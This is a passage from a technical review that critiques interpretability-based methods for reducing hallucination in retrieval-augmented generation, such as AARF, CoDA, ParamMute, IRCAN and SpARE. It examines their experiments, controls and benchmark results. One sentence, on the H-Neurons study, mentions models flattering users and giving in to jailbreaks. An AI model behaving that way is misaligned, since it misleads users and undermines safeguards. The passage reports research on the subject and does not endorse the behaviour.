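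The experiment never measured how often the model hallucinates, so it doesn't establish the claim. Noise in an important head could make every kind of text less likely, including hallucinated answers. If the probabilities of faithful and hallucinated answers fell equally, the model's choice between them might not change. Running the same test on hallucinated answers would help, and having the model write new answers with the components changed would test the claim directly.

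The feed-forward result has another weakness. Sun and colleagues chose the Knowledge FFNs using PKS, so these layers may change the prediction more than their neighbours do. If so, multiplying their output by ten would do more damage regardless of what they added.

A tenfold increase is also far outside the layer's normal range, and harm from a large increase doesn't imply that a small decrease would help. Training adjusts the layers to work together at their normal strength, so either increasing or decreasing a layer's output could make faithful text less likely. Likewise, the damage from adding noise to the copying heads doesn't show that strengthening them would help. AARF, the method Sun and colleagues built on these findings, strengthens copying heads and weakens Knowledge FFNs, but this experiment tested neither change.

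## Strengthening copying heads and weakening feed-forward layers during generation

AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN) rescales components while the model writes. Sun and colleagues tested it by having the model write new answers, which they hadn't done in their causal test.

### The algorithm

AARF repeats these steps for every token:

1. The program calculates the token's ReDeEP score.
2. If the score is at or below a threshold, the model continues as normal.
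3. If the score is above the threshold, the program multiplies the outputs of the chosen copying heads by a constant greater than 1 and those of the chosen feed-forward layers by a constant between 0 and 1.

The scores for the next token then become

$$f(x)=\sum_{l,h}\lambda^{l,h}\,\text{Attn}^{l,h}\,W_U+\sum_{l}\mu^{l}\,\text{FFN}^{l}\,W_U+x^{0}\,W_U$$

where λ is the larger constant for the chosen heads, μ is the smaller constant for the chosen layers, and both are 1 for everything else.

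| Test set | Model | Head factor | Layer factor | AARF threshold | ReDeEP threshold (token version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B | 5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-2-7B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-2-13B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-3-8B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

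On RAGTruth, AARF's threshold is lower than the one ReDeEP uses to flag a whole answer, so AARF probably changes tokens in many answers that ReDeEP would not flag. Sun and colleagues don't report how many tokens it changed. They searched more than 300 combinations of factors and thresholds but don't say what measure they used to choose between them.

It is also unclear which components AARF rescales. Its formula uses the detector's symbols for the chosen heads and layers. If the sets are the same, AARF on RAGTruth strengthens three heads in Llama-3-8B and cuts the output of 30 of its 32 feed-forward layers to a fifth of normal. That would probably ruin the generated text, so AARF may rescale fewer layers.

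The added computing time is also uncertain. ECS depends on last-layer vectors, so the program has to finish a full pass through the model before it can determine whether to intervene. To change the same prediction, it then has to run at least part of that pass again. Sun and colleagues say that calculating the scores takes up most of AARF's time, but they give no timings for AARF itself.

### An example, and how it can go wrong

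Suppose a document correctly gives Kazakhstan's capital as Astana, but the model has stored Nur-Sultan, the city's name from 2019 to 2022. A copying head adds 0.8 to the score of "Astana", and a feed-forward layer adds 2.0 to the score of "Nur-Sultan". If these are the only two candidates and nothing else affects their scores, "Astana" has a probability of 23%. Multiplying the head's contribution by 2 and the layer's by 0.5 changes the scores to 1.6 and 1.0, which raises the probability of "Astana" to 65%. The stronger RAGTruth factors change the scores to 4.0 and 0.4, which raises it to 97%.

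However, the same feed-forward layer can also support the document's answer, because its input already contains material from the document. Suppose it adds 5.0 to "Astana" as well as 2.0 to "Nur-Sultan", and a head that AARF doesn't rescale adds 3.5 to "Nur-Sultan". With the copying head's 0.8, the correct answer, "Astana", wins by 5.8 to 5.5. But PKS doesn't measure which answer a layer supports, so this layer's large effect could still push the token over the threshold. AARF would then double the copying head's contribution and halve the layer's, giving "Astana" 1.6 + 2.5 = 4.1 and "Nur-Sultan" 1.0 + 3.5 = 4.5, so the model would choose the wrong answer.

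### Why later layers matter

These sums leave out how later layers respond to the altered residual stream, so the two factors in the formula account for only part of the effect.

For example, a later head might cancel half of whatever the copying head adds to "Astana". Before the change, the copying head's net contribution is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Doubling its output gives 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, still less than the 1.0 for "Nur-Sultan", so the answer stays wrong. Copy-suppression heads could work like this, so strengthening the copying heads could also strengthen the suppression. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they removed ten heads at once and lost much of the gain from removing three.

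Normalisation adds another indirect effect. Llama models normalise the stream before each set of attention heads and each feed-forward layer, so a component's influence depends on the size of its output relative to the rest of the stream. If weakening several feed-forward layers shortens the stream's vector, the unchanged heads have more influence, including any that supply memorised answers. The altered vectors can also affect later tokens that attend to this position, even if those tokens' scores are below the threshold.

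### The trial

Sun and colleagues compared answers generated with and without AARF. They gave GPT-4o the question, the document and both answers, and used it to pick the more truthful answer or mark a tie.

| Test set | Model | AARF better | Tie | AARF worse | Share of decided cases won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | 155 | 185 | 110 | 58% |
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | 160 | 178 | 112 | 59% |
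| RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B | 170 | 183 | 97 | 64% |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-2-7B | 28 | 54 | 18 | 61% |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-2-13B | 30 | 57 | 13 | 70% |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-3-8B | 19 | 66 | 15 | 56% |

AARF won more often than it lost in all six comparisons. The differences on RAGTruth are larger than chance would likely produce. On Dolly (AC), this is true only of the Llama-2-13B result.

The benefit is modest, however. For Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, GPT-4o judged 34% of the answers better with AARF and 24% worse. Some of these judgements are probably noise, because GPT-4o was told in its prompt that ties were "generally not needed". Picking winners at random between equally good answers would add about equally to the wins and losses, so the 10-point gap is more informative than the 34% win rate. The gap doesn't show how much the hallucination rate fell, because nobody counted the hallucinations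 in the new answers.

The comparison may also have favoured AARF. The prompt printed in an earlier version of the paper labels the answers "AARF" and "Baseline", which shows the judge which one comes from the new method. The prompt in the final version uses the labels A and B, but AARF is A in every published example. The order of the answers can affect a language model's judgement, and Sun and colleagues don't mention swapping it.

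### What the winning answers look like

The final version includes three Llama-2-7B answers that GPT-4o preferred with AARF. They make its judgements look unreliable.

One question is how to boil potatoes so that they peel easily. The AARF answer recommends a drill, a toilet brush, a bucket and a hose, and cites passage 3, but these tools come from passage 1. The unmodified model correctly cites passage 3 for boiling the potatoes, scoring the skin and cooling them in ice water. Sun and colleagues present this as an example of AARF attributing content to passages more accurately, but AARF's attribution is less accurate here.

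Another example is a summary of an article about an American football player's murder conviction. The unmodified model adds that the jury deliberated for less than a day, which isn't in the article. The AARF summary leaves this out but says the case highlights a need for more thorough vetting of players, although the article says the league mostly does "a great job vetting its players".

In the last example, an overview of a sandwich shop, GPT-4o mainly praised the AARF answer for being more comprehensive. The answer adds a correct detail about free WiFi but also describes the shop as cozy, which isn't in the data.

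The researchers chose the three examples to illustrate AARF's advantages, but none clearly shows it removing a hallucination without adding another unsupported claim. Three examples are too few to show how often GPT-4o was wrong across the trial. Having people check a sample of its judgements would help, especially since RAGTruth already has guidelines for human annotators.

### Missing controls

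AARF changes heads and feed-forward layers together, so the trial doesn't show whether both changes help. Testing each change separately would be easy. The search included a head factor of 1, which leaves the heads unchanged, but Sun and colleagues don't report its results.

They also don't compare AARF with rescaling the same number of random components. The controls in their causal test can't replace this comparison, because that test changed the components in other ways. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) includes a similar control for image captioning. The study trained small adapters on heads that a diagnostic test had linked to errors. With adapters on random heads from the same layers, 40% of captions on 200 test images named an object that wasn't there, about the same as without any adapter. With adapters on the selected heads, 10% did. The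 choice of heads therefore mattered, though the full method also made captions much shorter, which gives fewer opportunities for errors.

The same problem could affect RAG. An answer can become more faithful by leaving out difficult details, and Sun and colleagues don't measure completeness separately. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found several shortcuts of this kind in models trained to write faithful long answers. On two of its question sets, one training method made Qwen models decline 44% to 76% of questions. Another method, which penalised copying, made Llama models write answers 56% to 89% as long as the original model's. Some of the other methods made Llama models copy more from the documents. AARF involves no such training, but strengthening copying heads could plausibly increase copying too, so a trial should measure how much the model copies.

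Sun and colleagues say that AARF doesn't affect coherence or writing quality, but they support this only with the three examples. They don't test unrelated skills such as arithmetic. The threshold limits how often AARF intervenes, but it can't protect those skills if most tokens score above it.

### Changing attention to individual tokens

AARF strengthens everything a copying head carries, including material from irrelevant parts of the prompt. *CoDA* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how much each token contributes, and does so in all the heads of selected layers.

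To choose the layers, CoDA calculates ECS and PKS for hallucinated and factual tokens, adds up each score from the first layer onwards, and measures what share of the total comes from PKS. This share is almost the same for both kinds of token in early layers but differs in the middle and late ones. CoDA intervenes in the layers where the product of this difference and the average share is highest.

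While the model writes, the program picks the document tokens that receive the most attention on average and uses them as anchors. For each head, it measures how similar every token's value vector (the information the head would carry from that token) is to those of the anchors. It rescales the similarities to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the attention on token *j* by

$$w_j=\alpha+(2-2\alpha)\,\sigma\big(\kappa(S_j-0.5)\big)$$

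Here *S* is the rescaled similarity, α is the minimum weight, κ controls how sharply the weight changes, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and κ is 10, a token with a similarity of 1 gets a weight of 1.49, and a token with a similarity of 0 gets 0.51. If a head puts 0.30 of its attention on "Astana", which has a similarity of 1, that attention rises to 0.45.

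The formula doesn't rescale the weights to sum to one again, so a head that mostly attends to tokens like the anchors also becomes stronger overall. CoDA resembles AARF in this respect, although CoDA's weights always stay below 2. The anchors are just the tokens with the most attention, so if the model attends to the wrong passage, CoDA will strengthen its attention to that passage.

### AARF as a baseline

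Shi and colleagues ran ReDeEP's mitigation method, which is AARF, as a baseline on six question-answering datasets. The measure is context recall, which they define as the percentage of facts in an answer that the document supports:

| Dataset | Ordinary RAG | AARF | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.3 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| NQ | 53.1 | 61.0 | 63.1 |
| NewsQA | 60.3 | 65.1 | 68.6 |
| SearchQA | 66.8 | 71.6 | 80.9 |
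| SQuAD | 77.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| TriviaQA | 61.8 | 61.2 | 63.1 |

These results are better evidence for AARF than the original trial, because they come from another research group and don't depend on choosing between two answers. AARF improved context recall by 4 to 8 percentage points on five datasets and made almost no difference on TriviaQA. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning on four of the six datasets. Two prompts meant to make the model follow the document did worse than ordinary RAG in 11 of 12 comparisons, so a simple instruction might not have achieved the same gain.

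However, context recall doesn't measure completeness, so an answer that gives one supported fact and omits everything else scores 100%. Shi and colleagues also don't say which factors, thresholds or components they used for AARF, so we can't tell from the table what effect the original settings had.

CoDA beat AARF on all six datasets, by 1.5 to 9.3 points. The paper states that CoDA has the best context recall on every dataset, but its results show one other method slightly ahead on NQ and another on TriviaQA. The paper does not compare CoDA with versions that use randomly chosen layers or anchors, so it is unknown how much CoDA's selection contributes.

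Shi and colleagues repeated the pairwise comparison on RAGTruth, again with GPT-4o as the judge. AARF won about 160 to 170 of the 450 comparisons with each unmodified model and lost 101 to 113, which is close to the original result. CoDA beat AARF in 56% to 61% of cases. For Dolly (AC), the paper reports CoDA win rates of 60% to 70%, but these match the published counts only if ties are excluded.

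The notes on individual cases are another reason to be careful with win counts. CoDA was preferred to AARF in four of the five published comparisons, but in three of those wins both answers gave the same facts. One of the three was preferred because it ended with "Therefore, the answer is 1994", and another because it put quotation marks around a robot's name. Only the remaining win involved a real hallucination, where AARF's answer invented percentages for heart disease risk factors.

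CoDA made answers 15% to 17% slower in the main timing test. In a separate test, the slowdown was 25% for a 100-token prompt and 13% for a 2,600-token one. When Shi and colleagues added unrelated passages to the document, context recall fell less with CoDA than with AARF or ordinary RAG.

### Other methods that use attention to the document

AARF strengthens the same heads whenever it intervenes, although Li and colleagues found that a head's role can change with the prompt. *HAVE* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by setting each head's weight separately for each input. It also corrects attention weights for the length of each token's value vector, because attention alone can misidentify the more influential token. For example, a token with 60% of a head's attention and a value vector of length 1 contributes 0.6, while one with 20% and a vector of length 5 contributes 1.0.

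*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) provides more direct evidence that increasing attention can help. When a model answered from memory, increasing attention to the answer in the document could make it switch to that answer. One head often attended strongly to the document's answer even when the model didn't use it, which fits Sun and colleagues' view that models can find the right information and then lose it. The paper's practical method, however, leaves attention unchanged and adds the text that this head attends to as a hint in the prompt. This produced more faithful answers than ordinary prompting or contrastive decoding on Vicuna models and Llama-3-8B.

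Another option is to change only the final prediction. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) found that the correct token was usually among the model's ten most likely choices even when the model didn't pick it. Its method uses attention to identify relevant words in the document and raises their probabilities. No layers come after this change, so none can counteract it within the same prediction. But the method would probably not fix the ultrasound answer, because the wrong numbers also come from the document.

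Attention can also guide training. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses a probe to find statements in the document that conflict with the model's memory, then trains the model to attend to them more. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) produces unfaithful answers by switching off heads that copy from the document, then uses those answers as negative examples in training. Unlike AARF, both methods change the model's weights, so the remaining components can adapt to the change during training.

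## Suppressing feed-forward layers, neurons and learned features

AARF's trial doesn't show what weakening feed-forward layers does by itself. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) left the attention heads unchanged and switched off eight feed-forward layers. Other researchers rescale single neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder, hoping to change less of the model.

### How ParamMute chooses its layers

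A neuron here is one key-value pair in a feed-forward layer. ParamMute counts a neuron as active if its value vector gets a weight above zero, and compares the share of active neurons in unfaithful and faithful answers:

$$\Delta R^{l}=\overline{R}^{\,l}_{\text{unfaithful}}-\overline{R}^{\,l}_{\text{faithful}}$$

Here *R* with a bar is the average share of active neurons in layer *l*. If 46% of a layer's neurons are active in unfaithful answers and 43% in faithful ones, the gap is 0.03. The method picks the layers with the largest gaps. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it picks eight of the 32 layers. These layers are typically 60% to 85% of the way through a network. The pattern also appeared in Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B, which are much larger than most models in this research.

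The share doesn't account for strength, so a neuron with a weight of 0.01 counts as much as one with a weight of 5. The labels are a bigger problem because the model had never seen the document when it gave the answers labelled unfaithful. The researchers asked the model each question five times without a document and kept the most common answer if it appeared at least three times. They labelled that answer unfaithful if GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus both found that it conflicted with the document. The label therefore shows that the model's memory was wrong, and the chosen layers may just be those that are more active when the model doesn't know the answer.

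Huang and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to faithful and unfaithful answers when the layers were weakened. Unfaithful answers became less likely. The paper contradicts itself on faithful answers, which became more likely according to one paragraph and slightly less likely according to the next. This matters because a change that made every answer less likely would be damaging the model generally, not selectively suppressing unfaithful answers.

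### How much of the gain comes from suppression

After switching the layers off, ParamMute trains the model on 32,580 questions with documents, using small added weight matrices. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\tfrac12\ln P(y\mid q,c)+\tfrac12\max\{0,\ \gamma-\ln P(y\mid q,c)+\ln P(y\mid q)\}$$

where *y* is the correct answer, *q* the question and *c* the document. The first term rewards the correct answer when the document is present. The second is zero only if that answer is at least $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely with the document as without it. The margin γ rises from 1 to 5 during training, so the required ratio grows from 2.7 to 148. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with the document must end up giving it about 0.006 without. The training therefore teaches the model to use documents and also to stop giving correct answers from memory.

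The test used six question-answering datasets, restricted to questions where the model's memory conflicts with a correct document. Alongside context recall, the researchers measured memory recall, which indicates how far the answers rely on memory. These are averages over the six datasets:

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Context recall | Memory recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 63.4 | 10.9 |
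| Suppression only | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Training and suppression (ParamMute) | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Training, with random feed-forward layers suppressed | 67.7 | 7.2 |
| Training, with the lowest feed-forward layers suppressed | 62.3 | 7.2 |

Suppression alone gives 84% of the full method's gain in context recall and training alone gives 99%, so their gains overlap almost entirely. Once the model is trained, adding suppression raises context recall by 0.07 points, far less than chance variation. Its only visible benefit at that point is a drop in memory recall from 7.0 to 6.2.

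In a trained model, suppressing random layers lowers context recall by 1.8 points, while suppressing the chosen layers does not lower it. The choice therefore matters mainly because these layers are safer to suppress, which is a narrower result than the paper suggests. There is no random control for suppression without training, where the gain was large. The CoDA paper's figures for ordinary RAG on these datasets match ParamMute's, so its results for AARF are roughly comparable. They average 68.2, about the same as suppression alone.

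Other kinds of training do nearly as well. DDR, which trains a model to prefer its more accurate answers, also averages 69.5 on context recall, with a memory recall of 6.9. On ConFiQA, a set with false documents, Huang and colleagues report that ParamMute gains 54.6 points over ordinary RAG, but ordinary fine-tuning already gains 51.9. KAFT, which trains on altered documents, reaches 71.0 there, compared with ParamMute's 69.8. ParamMute has a clearer lead when the input also contains two other retrieved passages, averaging 71.1 on context recall against 68.7 for ordinary fine-tuning, though that comparison doesn't include a version with ParamMute's training and no suppression.

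### What the suppressed layers were doing

With the eight layers off, the trained model scored 9.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 64.1% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that ParamMute suppresses memorised knowledge effectively. But each maths problem states the numbers it needs, so the layers must do more than store facts.

The trained model scored 54.4% with the layers at half strength and 63.7% at full strength. An operator could therefore turn the layers off only for questions that come with documents. That wouldn't help when the answer has to be worked out from the documents, such as a growth rate calculated from a financial report. Suppression also lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 45.6% on CoQA, whose questions ordinarily come with a passage. The paper describes these tests as closed-book, but if the model did receive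 the passages, suppression made it worse at answering from a supplied text too.

FACTUM found that correct citations came with stronger feed-forward updates, which is another reason to doubt that these layers are simply harmful. Memorised answers also come through other parts of the model. Huang and colleagues read 50 of ParamMute's errors and traced 11 to memory. For eight of these 11 questions, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times. Another 34 errors were partly correct answers or mistakes in the dataset, so the recall figures understate how often the model was right.

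Two later methods replace this suppression, which switches the same layers fully off for every question and so can't adapt to each one. *CoRect* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis about feed-forward layers but corrects the hidden state during generation, with no training. *SPARK* (2026) freezes the model and trains a small policy that sets how much the model's memory contributes. On two Qwen3 models, it matched or beat the best competing method on average, both when the document was right and the model's memory was wrong and when the reverse was true.

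### Strengthening a handful of neurons

In *IRCAN*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that help a model use its context and strengthened them. Their main test was Memo-Trap's proverb task. For example, when a model is told to end "Long absent, soon" with "returned", it tends to write the proverb's usual ending, "forgotten".

The method records a neuron's activation for the question alone, $v_0$, and again with the context added, $v_1$. It then moves the neuron from one value to the other, keeping the context in place, and adds up the effect on the probability *P* of the correct answer:

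$$\text{Attr}=(v_1-v_0)\int_0^1 P'\big(v_0+\alpha(v_1-v_0)\big)\,d\alpha=P(v_1)-P(v_0)$$

The paper gives only the integral, which it approximates in 20 steps. Because only one neuron's value changes at a time, the integral equals the difference on the right. If "returned" has a probability of 0.40, and resetting the neuron to the value it has without the context lowers that probability to 0.37, the score is 0.03.

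For each example, the program lists up to 20 neurons with the highest scores. It keeps between one and 16 that appear on the most lists and multiplies their weights by a factor between 2 and 20. The same neurons then stay strengthened for every input. The researchers chose the number and the factor on half of the data and tested on the other half:

| Model | No change | Contrastive decoding | IRCAN | Both |
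|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 23.2% | 24.5% | 24.7% | 27.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 24.5% | 44.6% | 56.1% | 61.8% |
| Amber-7B | 25.0% | 36.1% | 41.2% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.3% | 39.7% | 47.8% | 54.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 27.1% | 39.2% | 52.2% | 58.6% |

These gains are large for so few neurons. They are more convincing because strengthening an equal number of random neurons, repeated ten times, left accuracy close to that of the unmodified model. But this control is weak, since most neurons have little effect on any given answer. Neurons from the same layers with similarly high activity would make a stricter comparison.

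IRCAN's results are weaker on multiple-choice questions, where ChatGPT wrote a context arguing for a wrong option and the model is meant to choose it. IRCAN beat contrastive decoding in only three of eight comparisons. For the chat versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B, it changed accuracy by less than three points, while contrastive decoding added 7 to 13 points. None of these tests uses retrieved documents, and Shi and colleagues leave RAG to future work.

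IRCAN caused serious losses on some general benchmarks, although the IRCAN paper concludes that the method rarely affects a model's general abilities. GSM8K accuracy fell from 50.7% to 36.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 23.1% to 12.4% for Llama-2-13B. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.8% to 57.8%. Llama-2-7B gained the most on Memo-Trap but lost only half a point on average over six benchmarks, so models that benefit more from IRCAN don't always lose more general ability.

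Most of the context neurons are in the top layers, with fewer in the middle. Some may therefore be in layers like those ParamMute switches off, though neither paper tests this. If so, switching off those layers would remove neurons that help the model follow a document along with those that don't.

### Later work on neurons

*Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) applies neuron selection to RAG. It identifies neurons tied to memorised knowledge and others tied to the retrieved documents, then deactivates one group to shift which source the model's output reflects.

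Other work looks for neurons tied to hallucination in general. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict hallucinations across varied settings. Changing those neurons affected over-compliance, a tendency to go along with the user that also appears as flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Weakening them may not help in RAG, because if they make a model accept whatever its prompt contains, the change could also make it rely less on correct documents.

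*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues didn't measure whether the same neurons turn up in different tasks. They showed that a classifier trained on one dataset works on others, but this can happen even if the neurons differ, because many different sets of neurons may carry similar information.

### Steering with sparse features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these into distinct features. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) introduces SpARE, a method that uses such features to push a model towards answering from the document or from its memory.

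They gave models questions with conflicting documents and sorted the cases by which answer the model chose. As RAGLens does for hallucinations, SpARE ranks features by mutual information, here with the model's choice. It then divides the best ones into a document group *D*, more active when the model followed the document, and a memory group *M*. To favour the document, it changes the hidden state *h* at the last token of the prompt:

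$$h'=h+\alpha\Big(\sum_{i\in D}\max\{\bar z_i-z_i,0\}\,d_i-\sum_{i\in M}\min\{z_i,\bar z_i\}\,d_i\Big)$$

Here *z* is a feature's current strength, *z* with a bar is its average strength in the cases that define its group, *d* is its direction, and α sets the size of the change. If a document feature has a strength of 1 and an average of 3, and a memory feature has a strength of 1.5 and an average of 2, the edit with α at 1 raises the document feature to 3 and lowers the memory feature to 0.

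The formula limits each edit to prevent overshoot, but the published settings for α, which run from 1.8 to 3, undo that limit. At α = 2, the setting for Llama-3-8B, the document feature's contribution rises to 5 and the memory feature's falls to −1.5, a value the autoencoder itself cannot produce.

The table shows the percentage of answers on NQ-Swap that exactly match the intended one. In the "solved examples" column, the prompt includes three conflicts settled in the desired way.

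| Model | Aim | No change | Contrastive decoding | Solved examples | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Document | 41.7 | 54.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Document | 42.7 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Document | 46.0 | 63.1 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Memory | 22.2 | 31.2 | 31.7 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Memory | 26.6 | 33.7 | 43.7 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Memory | 26.3 | 41.2 | 43.1 | 44.1 |

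SpARE scores highest in every row. When the aim is to follow the document, solved examples score only 4 to 6 points lower and need no access to the model's internals, but they are less dependable. On Macnoise, another set of conflicts, they lowered the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that followed the document from 69.4% to 51.8%, while SpARE raised it to 92.2%.

When SpARE only removed the undesired features, without adding any, the model gave neither the document's answer nor the memorised one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SpARE removes the original behaviour effectively. But if the removed features only favoured one source, the model should have fallen back on the other. The model may need those features to answer at all, or the overshoot may have disrupted something else. Editing random features by the same amount would help separate these explanations, but the paper's ablations don't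 include this test.

SpARE worked best in the middle layers, earlier than most of the feed-forward layers that ReDeEP and ParamMute weaken. It needs a trained autoencoder for each layer it edits, and training each one for Llama-2-7B took about 300 hours on an A100 GPU. It changes only the hidden state from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. That may be enough for a name or a date, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test long answers like those in RAGTruth.

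Later studies apply the same tool to RAG more directly. Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, identify features for choosing between context and memory, and others for choosing between answering and refusing. Giannetti, Trappolini and colleagues, in *The Mechanics of Interference*, intervene on features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models that are misled by some documents on the right topic. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) argues for choosing features by their statistical link to a behaviour, because written descriptions of features are often ambiguous and hard to generalise.

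### Correcting answers with RAGLens

RAGLens uses its features mainly to give feedback. Xiong and colleagues took 450 RAGTruth answers by Llama-2-7B and asked the same model to rewrite each one after telling it either that the answer might be hallucinated or which words looked suspicious. This feedback didn't change the model's internals, so an improved answer doesn't show what the features do during generation.

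| Judge | Original | After a general warning | After marking the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.8% | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| o3 | 64.4% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| Two people, on 45 answers | 71.1% | 62.2% | 55.6% |

The share of hallucinated answers fell for every judge, by 4 to 6 points according to the model judges. The human figures correspond to 32, 28 and 25 answers out of 45. The experiment lacks a control that requests a check and rewrite of the answer without the detector's help, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt alone. Marking random words would be a good test of whether the features point to the right places.

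In a few examples, the researchers did change a feature while the model was writing. Feature 22790, the one for unsupported numbers and dates, becomes active just before the model writes them. In one case, the source gave no age and the model had written "at the age of". The model then wrote 25 with the feature at zero, 30 at −20, and "an unspecified age" at +20.

Strengthening a feature that predicts hallucination therefore prevented a hallucination. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the feature reflects the model's awareness that the detail may be unsupported. Their evidence is four short examples with two features, but it shows a risk in every method that suppresses units because they are more active in bad answers. Some of those units may be warning signals, and removing them would make the answers worse.

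Another obstacle is that some features become active only on the wrong word itself or after it, when changing them can no longer prevent the error. Xiong and colleagues give this as a reason for relying on rewrites.

### Whether smaller units do less damage

| Method | What it changes | Random units for comparison | Damage to other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParamMute | 8 of 32 feed-forward layers | Yes, in the trained model only | GSM8K: 9.9%, against 64.1% with ordinary fine-tuning |
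| IRCAN | 1 to 16 neurons | Yes, the same number, ten times | GSM8K: from 50.7% to 36.9% for Llama-3-8B |
| SpARE | Under 0.05% of the features in six layers of Gemma-2-9B | No | No test on unrelated tasks |
| RAGLens, direct edits | One feature | No | No test on unrelated tasks |

IRCAN did less harm than ParamMute on the same maths test, but the two methods were tested on different versions of Llama-3-8B and were designed for different tasks. No study in this group compares layers, neurons and features on the same documents at equal gain.

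The ParamMute paper comes closest to testing which size of unit to suppress. Suppressing only the feed-forward parts of transformer layers gave a context recall of 69.5, compared with 62.5 for suppressing whole layers, attention included. Suppressing an equal number of individual weights, scored by their effect on the loss, gave 68.7. This last comparison changed both the scoring rule and the size of the unit, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. Pham and colleagues found that changing selected attention heads worked better than changing whole layers in all four of their models, though only for conflicts between two memorised facts.

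A method's effect depends on how strongly it changes each unit as well as how many units it changes. When Shi and colleagues held the number of neurons at 14 in Llama-2-7B and varied the multiplier on their weights, accuracy on Memo-Trap rose up to a multiplier of seven, then fell.

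## When rescaling helps, when it harms, and what else works

AARF, ParamMute and most of the other methods push a model towards the document. Whether this improves the answers depends on which source is right:

| | Memory right | Memory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Document right | Nothing to correct, but the push can still damage the answer | The push corrects errors |
| Document wrong | The push creates errors | The answer is usually wrong either way |

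Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the retrieved document and the model's memory are both right on 500, only the document is right on 300, only memory is right on 100, and neither is right on 100. The model follows the document in 80% of conflicts, and an intervention raises this to 95%. The intervention corrects 45 answers and spoils 15, a net gain of 30. If it also spoils 4% of the answers where both sources are right, another 20 answers become wrong and the net gain falls to 10.

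In general,

$$\text{net gain}=a\,g-b\,h-c\,d$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of questions on which only the document, only memory and both are right. The intervention corrects a fraction *g* of the first group and spoils fractions *h* and *d* of the other two. With 400 such conflicts and the same rates, it breaks even when the document is right in 267 of them, or two thirds.

Pushing a model toward its retrieved documents can reduce accuracy even when most of the documents are correct. Suppose 90% of documents are correct, the model knows 95% of the answers, and the two sources err independently. Then only the document is right on 4.5% of questions, and only the model's memory is right on 9.5%, so a push that is equally strong in both cases does more harm than good. Under these assumptions about errors and the push, it helps only if the document is right more often than memory.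 That is likely for a company's private records, which the model has never seen, but much less likely for general knowledge.

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) scores models on both rows of the table by averaging their accuracy with correct documents and with wrong ones. When the document is wrong, a model can answer correctly only from memory, so one that can do so for 60% of the questions can average at most 80%. A model that always repeats the document can average at most 50%.

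### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding (CAD), the best-known form of contrastive decoding, pushes towards the document without changing any components. At each step it compares the model's predictions with and without the document:

$$q(y)\propto p_{\text{doc}}(y)\left[\frac{p_{\text{doc}}(y)}{p_{\text{mem}}(y)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

Suppose "Astana" has a probability of 0.6 with the document and 0.2 without it, and "Nur-Sultan" has 0.4 with it and 0.8 without it. With α at 1, CAD multiplies each answer's probability with the document by its ratio to the probability without it. "Astana" gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and "Nur-Sultan" gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the probability of "Astana" rises to 0.9 after normalisation. CAD would favour the document's answer just as strongly if the document were wrong. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy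 Constraint* (2024) reports that CAD's developers set α to 1 for all models on knowledge conflicts. *CoCoA* argues that a fixed α corrects too much when the sources agree and too little when they conflict only slightly.

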